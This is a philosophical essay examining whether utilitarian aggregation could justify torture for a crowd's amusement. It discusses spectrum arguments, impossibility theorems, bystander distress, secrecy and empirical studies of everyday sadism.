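The suffering of a hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees is worse than that of one person scalded at 200 degrees, and the suffering of ten thousand people at 199.98 degrees is worse again. If we continue in this way, we reach a huge crowd in water that is only mildly uncomfortable, and by transitivity the crowd's discomfort is worse than the one person's scalding. If discomfort begins at 105 degrees, the chain has 9,500 steps, and the number of people in the final crowd is a 1 followed by 19,000 zeros.

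That number is a good reason to keep this conclusion separate from the one the utilitarian sum gives. If its premises are true, the chain shows that *some* number of small harms outweighs a great one. It gives no reason to think that 501 would be enough, or any other number of people who could fit in a stadium.

It also compares pains only with other pains, so applying it to the arena requires a further premise, that enough enjoyment can outweigh all those specks of dust. This seems plausible because most people would put up with a speck to watch a good match, but anyone who thinks pleasure can never make up for another person's pain will reject it.

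Most critics reject an earlier step, Replacement. One reader of the post replied that a trillion radio waves will never dislodge an electron as a single gamma ray can, and that torture activates different nerve fibres from a speck of dust. This may show that agony and irritation differ in kind, but it doesn't show which step to reject, because water at 150 degrees and water at 149.99 presumably affect the nerves in almost exactly the same way. A critic of Replacement must hold that somewhere on the scale, one pain is worse than any number of pains that nobody could tell apart from it. Bentham's Bulldog adds that shortening the pains raises the same difficulty. If 100,000 pains lasting 9 minutes and 59 seconds are worse than one lasting ten minutes, repeating the step implies that enough one-second pains are worse too.

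A few philosophers, including Rachels and Larry Temkin, reject transitivity instead. Bentham's Bulldog replies that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and end up where he started, three pennies poorer. Mogensen cannot take rejecting transitivity seriously.

Bentham's Bulldog also doubts the opposing intuition that no number of dust specks could matter enough, because people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. Chappell and Meissner say the same about Jones's audience. This is a fair point about numbers with thousands of zeros, but it does not help with the worked example. Anyone can picture 501 people in a small theatre, and most of us still think they should not have a man tortured for their amusement. A utilitarian could say that the example makes the pleasure too large compared with the pain, and perhaps it does. But the smaller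 he assumes the pleasure is, the more he relies on sizes that nobody has measured.

### Taking turns in the arena

Derek Parfit's argument for adding up, which Chappell and Meissner set out, does not rely on the chain. Suppose we think it better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of other people an extra minute each. If we made that choice once for each member of a community of just over a million people, everybody would gain a year. But if we had given everyone else a minute each time instead, everybody would have gained about two years, so the rule that seemed to protect individuals leaves all of them worse off.

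The argument can be adapted to the arena. Suppose 1,001 sadists agree to take turns as the victim. Each loses 1,000 units from being tortured once and gains 2,000 in total from watching the other thousand sessions. According to the sum, everyone ends up 1,000 units better off. Chappell and Meissner would add that the value of each session does not depend on whether the others take place, so a single torture with a thousand spectators is worth having too.

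One might object that the members of this club get something in return for their agony, while the man in the arena does not. Chappell and Meissner reply that morality often asks people to bear costs for others without compensation, as when the rich pay taxes to help the poor. This rebuts the view that uncompensated harm is never justified, but one can accept the taxes and still hold that such harm becomes unjustifiable well before it reaches torture.

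Many people would refuse to join the club however large it was, so they must doubt that small pleasures can make up for agony even within one life. Magnus Vinding's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* (Center for Reducing Suffering) cites an informal survey of 99 people, roughly 45 per cent of whom said they would not endure one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. The survey is too small to show much about people in general, but it suggests that the assumption behind the threshold is not obvious to everyone.

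### Giving extreme suffering priority

Someone who shares this doubt might give extreme suffering absolute priority. On this view, we compare outcomes first by how much extreme suffering they contain, and consider milder pains and pleasures only to break ties. There is then no threshold number, because the pleasure of any number of spectators can't make up for the agony. The guard must also spare the victim the extra unit of pain, provided it is part of the extreme suffering.

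Mogensen derives a view of this kind from premises that many people already accept. One is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. Another is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy lives. He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the comparison.

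He uses the structural assumptions to strengthen the claim about tortured lives. If one tortured life were no worse than some number of slightly bad lives, then ten tortured lives would be no worse than ten times that number of slightly bad lives, and so on for any number of tortured lives, which contradicts the premise. So one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Since enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of happy ones, adding one tortured life makes a population worse, no matter how many wonderful lives we add with it.

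This conclusion concerns creating whole lives, so it does not directly settle how much a man's hour in the arena should count. Mogensen does not endorse it either. Some future life will almost certainly be that terrible, so the conclusion seems to imply that it would be better if nobody were ever born again. Absolute priority for preventing agony is also hard to accept when agony is only a risk. A chariot race might end in a crash that leaves a driver in agony, and if any chance of agony outweighs any amount of fun, the organisers should cancel the race however large the crowd.

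Negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise total pain, offers another way to stop the spectators' pleasure from outweighing the torture. It gives that pleasure no weight, so with no bystanders the torture scores −1,000 whether ten people watch or ten million. But it still adds up small pains. If cancelling the games would frustrate each would-be spectator by 1 unit, their total frustration would again outweigh the torture once there were more than 1,000 of them.

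Gustafsson (2022) adds up small pains in this way in *Against negative utilitarianism*. His main example compares two outcomes. In one, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, so negative utilitarianism implies that the outcome with the torture is better. Gustafsson thinks there is no comparable example against classical utilitarianism.

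Vinding's thought experiment "Torture for Micro Pleasures" compares two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of neither pleasure nor pain, followed by one micro pain, such as a pinprick. In the second, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has fifty years of micro pains, fifty years of micro pleasures and two more micro pleasures at the end. A micro pleasure is just intense enough to cancel a micro pain, so each of the others is better off by three micro pleasures in the second outcome. Classical utilitarianism therefore implies that the second outcome is better if there are enough people.

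Gustafsson replies that if the micro pleasures really match the pinpricks, most people would be better off in the outcome with the torture, and that anyone who doubts this is imagining pleasures that are too faint. Vinding objects that this assumes what the two sides disagree about, and ignores the person being tortured. Both objections seem fair. But the examples are not quite alike, because negative utilitarianism rejects an outcome that nearly everyone would consider better for every person, whereas classical utilitarianism sacrifices one person for the rest. The original complaint about the arena was the same, except that the arena also involved malice.

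Giving extreme suffering absolute priority avoids the torture in both examples. Gustafsson therefore offers another example with two possible outcomes. In one, everyone has a century of bliss, and one person then has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. Absolute priority favours the century of pain. Vinding suggests that there may be no sharp line between severe and milder pain, which makes the example harder to state. A defender of absolute priority would still have to explain how it works for pains close to the boundary.

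### What an impossibility theorem rules out

It would be convenient to let large numbers count when the stakes are similar and ignore them when they are not. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, a paper revised in 2025, proves that some ways of combining these aims are inconsistent. He assumes that well-being comes in numbers that we can compare between people, and asks for a transitive ranking of the ways it could be distributed among a given population. He then shows that no such ranking can meet all three of these conditions:

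1. An outcome that is better for everyone is better.
2. There is a fixed number of people whose sufficiently large gains justify a small loss to one person, however large the population is.
3. A sufficiently large gain to the worst-off person, who is below a poverty line, justifies a small loss to each of any number of the best-off people, who are above a higher line.

A simplified version of his proof needs only one poor person and 63 rich ones. Suppose the third condition lets us give the poor person 10 units if each rich person loses 1. We do this six times, so the poor person gains 60 and each rich person loses 6. Suppose the second condition lets us take 3 units from one person to give 5 to each of three others. We do this 21 times, taking from the poor person and choosing three new rich people each time. The poor person loses 63, and each rich person gains 5. Every step was permissible,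 but the poor person ends up 3 units worse off and each rich person 1 unit worse off.

The hedonic sum meets the first two conditions, so it must fail the third, which would protect a badly off victim from a large and comfortable crowd. Sakamoto finds that we can keep that protection if the second condition requires gains to a fixed proportion of the population instead of a fixed number. He constructs a ranking that does this, treats everyone alike and never counts an equalising transfer as making things worse. His construction assumes that the large gains are the same size in the two principles, and so are the small losses.

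The ranking's formula changes with the size of the population, so copying every person in two outcomes can reverse which of them is better. Sakamoto proves that no ranking can avoid this while keeping the other conditions. If we drop the poverty lines and protect every worse-off person from being outweighed by any number of small losses to better-off people, and also require that copying everyone never changes the ranking, we have to give the worst off absolute priority, however little they gain.

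Even the ranking Sakamoto recommends does not always protect the victim. He uses it to compare Omelas, where one person is at −100 and everyone else at 200, with a city where one person is at 0 and everyone else at 100. With the settings he chooses, Omelas scores about 140 and the other city about 80. The ranking protects the victim only when everyone else would lose little, and here each of them would lose 100 units by moving from Omelas to the other city. He suggests capping how much anyone's happiness can count, but then large gains to people who are already happy would count for almost nothing.

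## How the distress of the repulsed is meant to tip the balance

If enough small pleasures can outweigh one man's agony, then enough small pains can outweigh those pleasures. A hedonistic utilitarian who wants to condemn the Colosseum can therefore use the common defence and count the distress of bystanders, who presumably far outnumber the sadists. He may then not need to limit aggregation or give priority to extreme suffering.

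Bentham's discussion of highway robbery offers a good argument for this defence. A man who loses his money on the road suffers, and so do the creditor and the son who each expected some of it. Newspapers then carry the story across the country, and people who must travel feel less safe. According to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, each person's alarm is smaller than the victim's suffering, but so many people feel it that the total is much larger. A defender of utilitarianism can make the same argument about disgust at torture.

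### Who loses besides the victim

In Rome, the losers would include anyone sickened by seeing lions kill a Christian man and anyone horrified to hear about it. His family would lose him, and perhaps their income too. Other Christians would fear being next. Spectators might also hurt people later because the games had made them more brutal.

Bystander distress, the D in the formula, covers only the feelings of the sickened witnesses and of people horrified by the news. The other losses are further effects of the torture, and they are less open to the charge of circularity. A Christian can be terrified of the lions without having a view on whether the games are wrong, and a man beaten up by a brutalised spectator is in pain whatever anyone believes about the games.

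Bentham's analysis of the robbery has an obvious place for each of these further effects, but not for the revulsion of a stranger who never met the victim and is in no danger herself. The common defence relies mostly on people like her, though Bentham would still have counted her pain.

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick comes closer to discussing the repulsed bystander in *Methods of Ethics*, where he asks when a utilitarian should break with his society's accepted morality. He thought the reformer should count the pain of other people's disapproval, and the harm his example might do, because it is easier to weaken a moral rule than to establish a new one. A reformer who also condemns people for not following his new rule must count "the annoyance given to others". Kornegay (2004), in *Hare's Utilitarianism and the Free-Rider Problem*, reads Sidgwick as insisting that utilitarian calculations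 should not overlook offence to others.

It seems fair to extend this from moral reform to cruelty. But Sidgwick expected the reformer to annoy the people being condemned, and in Rome those would be the spectators. If the sum includes the bystander's horror at the crowd, it must also include the crowd's irritation with her for spoiling their enjoyment.

### What the bystanders add to the threshold

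The threshold number, (V + mD)/S, has two parts:

V/S + m(D/S)

In the example, 500 sadists would balance the victim's loss if nobody else minded. Each bystander raises that threshold by half a sadist, so 300 bystanders raise it by 150, to 650.

A defender can do better than this. People are often more disturbed by a cheering crowd than by a lone torturer, so each bystander's distress might grow by some small amount, d, for every sadist who attends. The formula becomes

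W = n(S − md) − V − mD

If md is at least as large as S, the first term is never positive, and no number of sadists can justify the torture. With 300 bystanders, a d of 1/150 of a unit is enough. I think this is the strongest version of the bystander defence, because it removes the threshold instead of just raising it.

However, this defence works only if the 10,000th spectator adds as much to each bystander's horror as the second did. That is hard to believe, since people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. If the bystanders' horror levels off while the sadists' pleasures continue to add up, there is again some number of sadists above which the sum favours torture. The bystanders must also know roughly how many people are enjoying it.

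### Changing the audience and nothing else

The table starts from the original example and changes one fact at a time. The victim suffers the same 1,000 units in every row.

| What changes | Sadists | Bystanders | W |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 600 | 300 | −100 |
| Another 100 sadists attend | 700 | 300 | +100 |
| No bystander ever finds out | 600 | 0 | +200 |
| The whole population, apart from the victim, is sadistic | 600 | 0 | +200 |
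| The news horrifies a million people | 600 | 1,000,000 | −999,800 |

The defender hopes for the case in the last row. But the victim could fairly ask why his protection should depend on how a million strangers feel, when he faces the same lions in every row.

The victim would also be safer if more people loved him. Suppose there are 700 sadists, so that the total is +100, and the victim has a wife and three children who each lose 40 units. The total falls to −60, and the torture is worse than doing nothing. If the organisers choose a man without a family instead, the total stays at +100, and the torture is better than doing nothing. Most of us would agree that killing a father does more harm than killing a man nobody will miss, but it is much harder to accept that this difference could make it right to throw the friendless man to the lions.

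Fear depends on the choice of victim too. Utilitarians often argue that sensible people will realise they could be next, and that their anxiety will outweigh the crowd's fun. This argument works well if the organisers pick victims at random, but badly if they pick only from a small, despised group that nobody else could join. Bentham noticed the extreme case of killing newborn infants, which cannot make anyone fear for his own life because everybody who hears of it is already too old to be a victim.

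*Torture vs specks sadist version*, a forum post, describes an extreme case of the isolated population. More people than we could write a number for each mildly want one man tortured for fifty years, and nobody minds. They have no particular reason for wanting this, and the post stipulates that their wish is "not up for grabs", so we cannot educate them out of it. The example concerns preferences, but a hedonist faces the same problem if each of these people would get a little pleasure from the torture.

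A worldwide audience may not tip the balance in the victim's favour either. *Utilitarianism and Animal Cruelty* (Davies, 2016) contrasts eating an animal with watching a televised bullfight. One animal can feed only a few people, so pleasing more diners means hurting more animals, but a single bullfight could entertain millions without causing the bull any extra pain. When a reviewer objected that televised bullfights also distress their opponents, Davies agreed that this distress must count but doubted that it would match the pleasure, because many people who hate cruelty would avoid watching or thinking about it, while fans would tune in.

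In the example, it takes two bystanders to cancel one sadist, so a larger audience makes the total worse only if it adds more than two distressed people for each new sadist. Suppose a broadcast becomes available to another million people, of whom 100,000 are sadists and 900,000 would be repulsed. If they all watch, the total falls by 700,000. But if four-fifths of the repulsed look away and feel nothing, only 180,000 are distressed, and the total rises by 20,000. Nine-tenths of these people may disapprove of the torture without tipping the balance, because their disapproval affects the sum only if they feel distress.

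How many people would look away and how much the rest would suffer are empirical questions. But the defender cannot assume that m is the number of people who think torture is wrong.

### Hiding the torture and hardening the public

Suppose the organisers of the original games can make only one improvement. They can give the victim a drug that spares him 299 of his 1,000 units of pain, or build a wall that stops the 300 bystanders from finding out about the games. The sadists will enjoy the games equally either way. The drug would bring the total to +199 and the wall would bring it to +200. If the only other options are to cancel the games or leave them as they are, a hedonistic utilitarian has to tell the organisers to build the wall and let the victim suffer all 1,000 units.

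Hiding something horrible can be a kindness, as when police screen off a fatal road accident to spare passers-by the sight. The screens do not make it any better that the accident happened, but in the utilitarian sum the wall makes holding the games better than cancelling them.

Sidgwick wrote that, under utilitarianism, it may conceivably be right to do something in comparative secrecy that would be wrong "in the face of the world". He admitted that most people would reject this, and he thought there were good utilitarian reasons to let them, since disapproval cannot discourage bad conduct that nobody hears about, and people who hide what they do tend to become less truthful. He concluded that utilitarians should keep fairly quiet about the idea that secrecy can make an act right.

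In their 2010 paper *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, they consider a surgeon who could kill one patient during a delicate brain operation and use his organs to save four others, without anyone suspecting. They accept that the surgeon should kill the patient, and add that this is one of the rare acts that are right only if the agent can expect perfect secrecy.

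In an interview reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer explains that people who see others breaking moral rules may start to break them for bad reasons. The surgeon's secrecy thus protects a useful rule, and the killing saves four lives. The wall round the arena may also protect a useful rule, but the torture gives the crowd an afternoon's entertainment, and all 300 units the wall adds in the example come from sparing people an unpleasant feeling.

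One might insist, as Brad Hooker does in *Publicity in morality* (2010), that moral rules must be suitable for people to acknowledge openly, teach their children and use to justify themselves to others. "Torture people only behind high walls" would presumably fail this test. But a utilitarian who adopts this test is no longer judging the torture just by adding up the feelings it causes.

People secretly enjoy the mistreatment of others in real life as well as in philosophers' examples. *Absurd Implications*, a set of course notes, quotes the facts of *York v. Story*, an American court case. In 1958, Angelynn York went to the police in Chino to report an assault. An officer made her undress and photographed her in indecent positions, despite her objections and for no lawful purpose. He later told her that the pictures had not come out and that he had destroyed them. In fact, he was passing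 them around the police department.

York objected to the photography, and any distress it caused her counts in the sum. But passing the pictures around caused her no further pain while she did not know about it. If even one officer enjoyed them and nobody was upset, the hedonic sum for passing them around was positive during that time. In one way this case is worse for the bystander defence than the arena case, because secrecy removed the victim's distress as well as the bystanders'.

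Organisers who cannot hide their games could try to get the public used to them. They would not have to make anyone indifferent, because in the original example the total reaches zero when each bystander's distress falls from 1 unit to two-thirds of a unit, and any further fall makes it positive. Teaching bystanders to enjoy the games would be even quicker. Each one who learned to do so would gain 2 units instead of losing 1, so changing 34 of the 300 would raise the total from −100 to +2. If the bystanders' distress is what makes the torture wrong, removing that distress is as good a solution as stopping the torture.

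### Replies about the real world

A utilitarian can reply that secret torture might be discovered. If the probability that the 300 bystanders will find out is p, the expected total for the walled games is 200 − 300p, which is negative only if p is greater than two in three. But if a leak would horrify a million people, the expected total is 200 − 1,000,000p, and any risk above one in 5,000 is enough to condemn the games. Where newspapers can spread the news that widely, this is a strong practical argument against secret torture. By this reasoning, though, anything that reduces the risk of a leak, such as employing fewer guards and paying them better, brings the torture closer to being permissible.

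Another reply is that populations with so many sadists and so few decent people do not exist. In *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, Sprigge (1965) defended utilitarianism against examples of unjust punishment, but his points apply here too. He argued that fanciful examples lose much of their force, and that if utilitarianism never clashed with ordinary moral feeling, it could not claim to criticise anyone's morality. R. M. Hare later argued that our intuitions are made for ordinary cases and may mislead us in strange ones.

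This is reasonable within limits, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether utilitarianism will recommend torture in practice. But large crowds have enjoyed cruelty, in the Colosseum and at bullfights, so the example is less fanciful than a population of sadists too large to write down. A critic can also reply that torture for fun would still be wrong if human beings were crueler than they are. Law makes a similar objection to the suggestion that sadists always feel guilty afterwards, which he calls "worryingly contingent".

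The utilitarian's best reply is that the indirect effects are large. Sidgwick observed that some conduct gives obvious pleasure while causing "far greater" harm that is more remote and that most of us only dimly recognise. Bentham explained how one crime can lead to others. It gives people the idea, and if it goes unpunished, it makes them less afraid of punishment. It also makes them less afraid of shame, because they see that at least one person does not share the general indignation. Six hundred cheering spectators would presumably weaken that fear much more than one robber on a road.

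This suggests that the harm from coarsened habits grows with the crowd. Let c be the average harm that each spectator later does to others because he attended. Leaving out the family's losses and other people's fear, the total is

W = n(S − c) − V − mD

If c is at least as large as S, there is no threshold number, just as there was none when each new sadist upset the bystanders enough. Even rare violence can make c this large. If one spectator in 500 goes on to inflict a single injury as bad as the victim's, the average is 1,000/500, or 2 units, which cancels the sadists' pleasure. The torture is then wrong however many people enjoy it, even if no bystander finds out and nobody is left who would be repulsed.

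This answers the verdict objection much better than bystander distress alone, and it may well be correct for any real society. But it depends on the spectators being able to become crueller and having someone to hurt later. If Law's fully hardened sadists watch one last torture on an island they will never leave, c could be close to zero, and a large enough crowd would again make the total positive.

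None of these replies answers the counting objection. They add to the losses counted against the torture, but each sadist's 2 units of pleasure still count in its favour.

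## What is known about the size of the pleasure and the distress

In a note to his chapter on when not to punish, Bentham observes that punishing a criminal gives pleasure to the victim and to anyone else who bears the criminal ill will. He counts this malicious pleasure as a benefit if it requires no extra punishment. But he would not have a judge punish anyone for its sake alone, because he thinks it is never "equivalent to the pain" of the punishment.

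Bentham offers no measurement, and the claim is hard to reconcile with his own arithmetic, since enough people who hate the criminal could together gain more than the criminal loses. He must have assumed that the crowd is small or its pleasure very faint. In his remarks on cruelty, he says that the pleasure may be faint or short and "must at any rate be impure", by which he means that pain is likely to follow it. Psychologists have since tested a similar idea.

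### What people feel when they hurt someone

Psychologists use "everyday sadism" to mean a taste for cruelty in apparently normal people. They measure it by asking how far people agree with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting". In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) tested whether the answers predict behaviour by offering 71 psychology students a choice of killing live bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring the pain of ice water. Anyone who chose to kill got three pill bugs and a modified coffee grinder. The grinder made a convincing crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

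About 27 per cent of the students chose to kill bugs and as many chose to help. Those with higher sadism scores tended to choose killing, but this result was statistically significant only after adjusting for gender and fear of bugs. Afterwards everyone rated how happy, excited and aroused they felt, from 1 to 5. Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who didn't. Students who killed more bugs also reported more pleasure.

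These ratings don't measure S, the difference the act makes to a person's feelings, because Buckels and colleagues compared people who had chosen different jobs. The high scorers who avoided the bugs reported especially little pleasure, so the gap may be due as much to their low spirits as to the killers' delight. *Those who (enjoy to) hurt* (2024) has a better design for estimating S. Its 120 participants rated their pleasure before and after each of two tasks, one in which they seemed to grind up bugs and one in which they seemed to blast another person with noise. Coldhearted people showed a larger rise in pleasure after the bug task. This rise is the right kind of quantity, though the task was very different from the arena.

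Buckels and colleagues ran a second study that comes closer to measuring how much people will do to be cruel. Another 71 students played a game of reaction speed against an opponent who did not exist. Whenever they won, they could blast the opponent with up to five seconds of loud noise, and the opponent never chose to blast them. Some of the students had to earn each blast by counting how often a letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense. Students with higher sadism scores did this more often. The claim in the published summary that only sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt someone is a little strong, because the link with sadism is only marginal (p = .08) once the analysis allows for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The study also tested only whether students would do a small amount of work.

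Chester, DeWall and Enjaian's *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (2019) provides better evidence that some people enjoy hurting others. It reports eight studies of 2,255 people. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive, towards innocent targets as well as people who had provoked them, and felt more pleasure during the aggression. According to Chester's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, participants in several studies chose how loud a noise to play into someone's headphones and for how long, and in another they chose how much hot sauce to give a person who hated spicy food.

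In one of the studies, the experimenters told half the participants that the noise had given the victim a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been just a little annoying. Sadists enjoyed themselves more than other people did when they thought the victim had suffered, and less when they thought the noise had done no harm.

This fits Bentham's definition, on which the pain only has to be supposed. The students who enjoyed blasting a non-existent opponent were also in much the same position as Smart's deluded sadist. A utilitarian might take the hint and tell the organisers of the games to hire actors and a good make-up artist. If all 600 sadists and all 300 bystanders fall for it, the total rises from −100 to +900, because nobody loses the victim's 1,000 units. Where a convincing fake is possible, then, the hedonic sum never favours the real thing merely because the crowd wants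 a show. (Chester's own practical suggestion runs the other way: show sadists that their victims are not suffering, and so spoil the fun.)

### How long the pleasure lasts

Chester and his colleagues also asked people how they felt soon after the aggression. Sadists reported more negative feelings, such as sadness and anger, so Bentham may have been right to call the pleasure impure. A defender of utilitarianism might hope that the bad mood fully cancels each sadist's pleasure. S would then be zero, and no number of sadists could justify the torture.

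The finding that negative feelings rose doesn't show that they outweighed the earlier pleasure. People also don't always feel worse after hurting someone. *The Pleasure of Revenge Predicts Both Vengeful and Benevolent Motivations* (Dyduch-Hazar, Mrozinski and Golec de Zavala, 2024) reports three studies with 860 people, which found more positive feeling and less negative feeling after an act of revenge. Revenge may differ from gratuitous cruelty because it settles a grievance. But Bentham's note was about vengeance, and this evidence counts against his suggestion that such pleasures turn sour. Even if sadists reliably felt worse afterwards, that would be a contingent fact about them, as Law says of guilt.

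People who enjoy aggression may also be more aggressive later. In *Aggression's Longitudinal Links With Forecasted (and Felt) Aggressive Pleasure* (2026), 469 undergraduates predicted how pleasant an aggressive act would feel, carried it out and then reported how it had felt. They did this on three occasions, and the better it felt on one, the more aggressive they were on the next. This gives some support to the utilitarian's best reply, that spectators go on to harm other people. But the study tracked the pleasure of aggressors, not of people who only watched, like the Romans in the stands, and it doesn't show how much harm follows outside a laboratory.

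The students' predictions were also broadly inaccurate, so an organiser could not reliably estimate S before the games by asking ticket-holders how much they expected to enjoy themselves.

Sadism questionnaires are a weak guide to how much pleasure people take in others' harm. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* (2025) had people read descriptions of others being harmed and say how they felt. Scores for everyday sadism correlated only weakly with positive feelings, at 0.13 for emotional harm and 0.22 for harm in general. Even the higher figure means that the scores account for about 5 per cent of the variation in how good people felt. The questionnaires may also fail to pick out enjoyment. Blötner and Mokros (2023), in *The next distinction without a difference*, found that scales for sadism and psychopathy largely measure the same thing, and a replication had the same result. This matters for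 the hedonic sum, since a man who hurts people because he doesn't care about them adds nothing to the pleasure side.

### What people will give up to avoid an ugly sight

The common defence works only if strangers are seriously distressed, and one way to measure their distress is to see what they will give up to avoid an unpleasant sight. Regehr, Williams and Buckels (2025), in *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad*, had students steer a stick figure towards either a smiling or a frowning face. The smile led to a pleasant photograph, and the frown to an unpleasant one, such as a gory injury, a suffering animal or a heap of garbage. The 197 students in the first study chose the frown 42.5 per cent of the time even when they had nothing to gain, and 60.2 per cent of the time when it also earned them points.

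People who find such pictures unbearable would not behave this way, though curiosity may explain some of it, because they couldn't see the photographs until they had chosen. In a second study, 191 students saw both photographs before choosing. The experimenters first told them to pick the pleasant one, and later let them pick the unpleasant one for anything from 0 to 50 points. This time, 51.8 per cent of the students did not choose the unpleasant photograph as often as the pleasant one at any number of points, but 18 students chose it at least half the time even for no points.

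About half of these people refused every offer, which seems to support the defender, but the points may have been worth very little to them, since the researchers adapted the task from an earlier one in which points bought nothing. Choosing the pleasant photograph also did not spare anyone the sight of the other, because both were already on the screen. Regehr and colleagues suggest that the frowning face, which in this version appeared after the choice, may have led students to think they had done something socially unacceptable. Some of the refusals may therefore reflect a wish not to be the sort of person who picks the gory photograph, and the sum counts that wish only if it comes with an unpleasant feeling.

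In two further studies, of 288 and 276 people, the researchers timed how long participants looked at each picture. Those with higher sadism scores spent less time on the pleasant pictures but no more time on the unpleasant ones. If spectators at a real torture were similar, watching might give them less pleasure than the experiments on inflicting harm suggest. Still, reactions to a photograph of a stranger's injury are a poor guide to how either sadists or people who are repulsed would react to a live victim in front of a noisy crowd.

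Distance probably matters too. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (2026), participants operated a machine that seemed to crush ladybugs and then rated how troubling and upsetting they had found it. They felt less bad when the killing was more remote. The study measured the feelings of those operating the machine, so applying the result to bystanders is a guess, but most of the million people whom the defender wants to count would be far from the torture and would only have read about it.

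### Paying to prevent harm

Economists often measure how much people dislike something by what they would pay to be rid of it. The same method could put a money figure on bystanders' distress at cruelty, which could then be compared with what sadists would pay to watch.

The figures would not measure feeling, which is all a hedonist is entitled to count. A rich bystander can offer more than a poor one who is just as upset. Offers also don't rise in proportion to the harm, as in the example of the birds. And a woman might give a month's wages to stop a torture because she thinks it is wrong, while feeling no worse than her neighbour who gives nothing.

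Experiments with real stakes don't remove this last problem. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) matched the strength of an electric shock to each participant's own sense of pain. Participants then traded shocks against money for themselves. In half of the trials the shocks were for them, and in the other half they believed a stranger would get the shocks. This makes it possible to compare two people's pain in terms of money. But the price someone puts on a stranger's shocks includes reluctance to cause them, which doesn't apply to a bystander.

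### Blame for gaining from misfortune

It is easier to collect people's moral judgments of malicious pleasure than to measure the pleasure itself. *Benefiting From Misfortune* (Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman, 2012) reports four studies about people who stand to gain from someone else's bad luck, for instance by betting that a natural disaster will happen or that a company's shares will fall. Participants blamed the bettors even though the bets neither caused the misfortune nor were meant to cause it. The evidence suggested that participants did so because they attributed wicked desires to the bettors.

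This is some evidence that the counting objection draws on a way of thinking that is common outside philosophy. People seem to think worse of someone who gains from another's loss, even if the gain does not affect the loss.

However, participants were judging the gambler, and the counting objection is about whether his enjoyment makes the outcome better. Smart thought we easily mistake our dislike of the deluded sadist for a judgement about his pleasure, so he would have expected people to condemn a harmless act because of the desires behind it. His critics think such desires deserve condemnation, so they would have expected the same result, and asking more people for their verdicts won't settle the disagreement.

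Ratings of blame also don't belong in the hedonic sum, because a person can blame a speculator severely without feeling distressed.

### No common scale

No study measures a torturer's pleasure, a victim's agony and a stranger's disgust on one scale. A researcher could ask sadists to rate their pleasure and strangers to rate their disgust from 1 to 5, but a 4 for pleasure need not be the same amount of feeling as a 4 for disgust. Whether such amounts exist at all is a theoretical question. The victim's agony is even harder to measure, because experimenters may not inflict it. Studies have instead used bursts of noise, hot sauce and tolerable shocks, and most of the supposed victims were never in pain.

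This may not matter when few people are involved. Most people will accept without an experiment that one torturer enjoys himself less than his victim suffers. But the common defence also has to work for a full arena, where small errors about each sadist's pleasure add up. In the worked example, if each of the 600 sadists gains 2.2 units instead of 2, the total goes from −100 to +20.

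## When bystanders are repulsed by harmless conduct

A stranger's disgust counts in the hedonic sum because it is unpleasant, and for no other reason. Disgust at a harmless act is unpleasant too, so it counts in the same way. Suppose two men live together as lovers in a town that abhors homosexuality. Their life together gives each of them 50 units of pleasure and injures nobody, but 300 neighbours know about it, and each loses 1 unit through disgust. The total for their living together is

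W = 100 − 300 = −200

The distress of 300 bystanders changed the total in the arena from +200 to −100, and the distress of 300 neighbours changes the total here from +100 to −200. Anyone who thinks the first calculation explains why the torture is wrong has to say why the second doesn't show that the two men ought to separate.

A defender might reply that the neighbours will mind the couple much less than decent Romans minded the lions, which is often but not always true. The philosopher C. L. Ten quotes Robert Paul Wolff's remark that a Catholic's mere presence may hurt a devout Calvinist as much as a blow to the face, in a chapter of his 1980 book on Mill that The Victorian Web hosts as *The Traditional Interpretation*. Large numbers can also make up for mild feelings, and the common defence already relies on this.

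### A hated minority

In his half of *Utilitarianism for and against*, Bernard Williams imagines a society with a small racial minority whose presence is neutral or mildly beneficial, apart from how other people feel about it. The other citizens are so prejudiced that they find the sight of these people, and even the knowledge that they are there, very disagreeable. Someone proposes removing the minority, since programmes to change the majority's attitudes would be slow and would probably fail. A utilitarian calculation might favour removal, even if the minority would find it unpleasant. The case for removal is stronger if the minority is smaller or the prejudice more severe, which is also when the minority most needs protection.

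R. M. Hare accepted an extreme version of this result. His theory counts desires instead of feelings, and he wrote that if a fanatic's desire to be rid of the Jews were stronger than all the Jews' desires to the contrary, it ought to prevail. He was confident that no such fanatic exists. In another chapter, *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* (The Victorian Web), Ten allows that Hare may be right about extermination. He is less confident about milder demands, such as treating a minority as inferior, withholding some of its rights or deporting it, where the answer may depend on how many people are on each side. Ten thinks that utilitarians who are sure the sum will favour toleration are showing their latent liberalism and underestimating how deep prejudice goes.

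Williams thought a utilitarian had a strong argument for giving the majority's discomfort no weight. Apart from this discomfort, the minority does no harm. A thoroughly utilitarian citizen would therefore see no sense in being upset by its presence, and would try to discount any distress he felt. Williams infers that he should also discount other people's distress when he works out what society should do. In general, the sum should leave out any discomfort that people feel only because their views are irrational by utilitarian standards.

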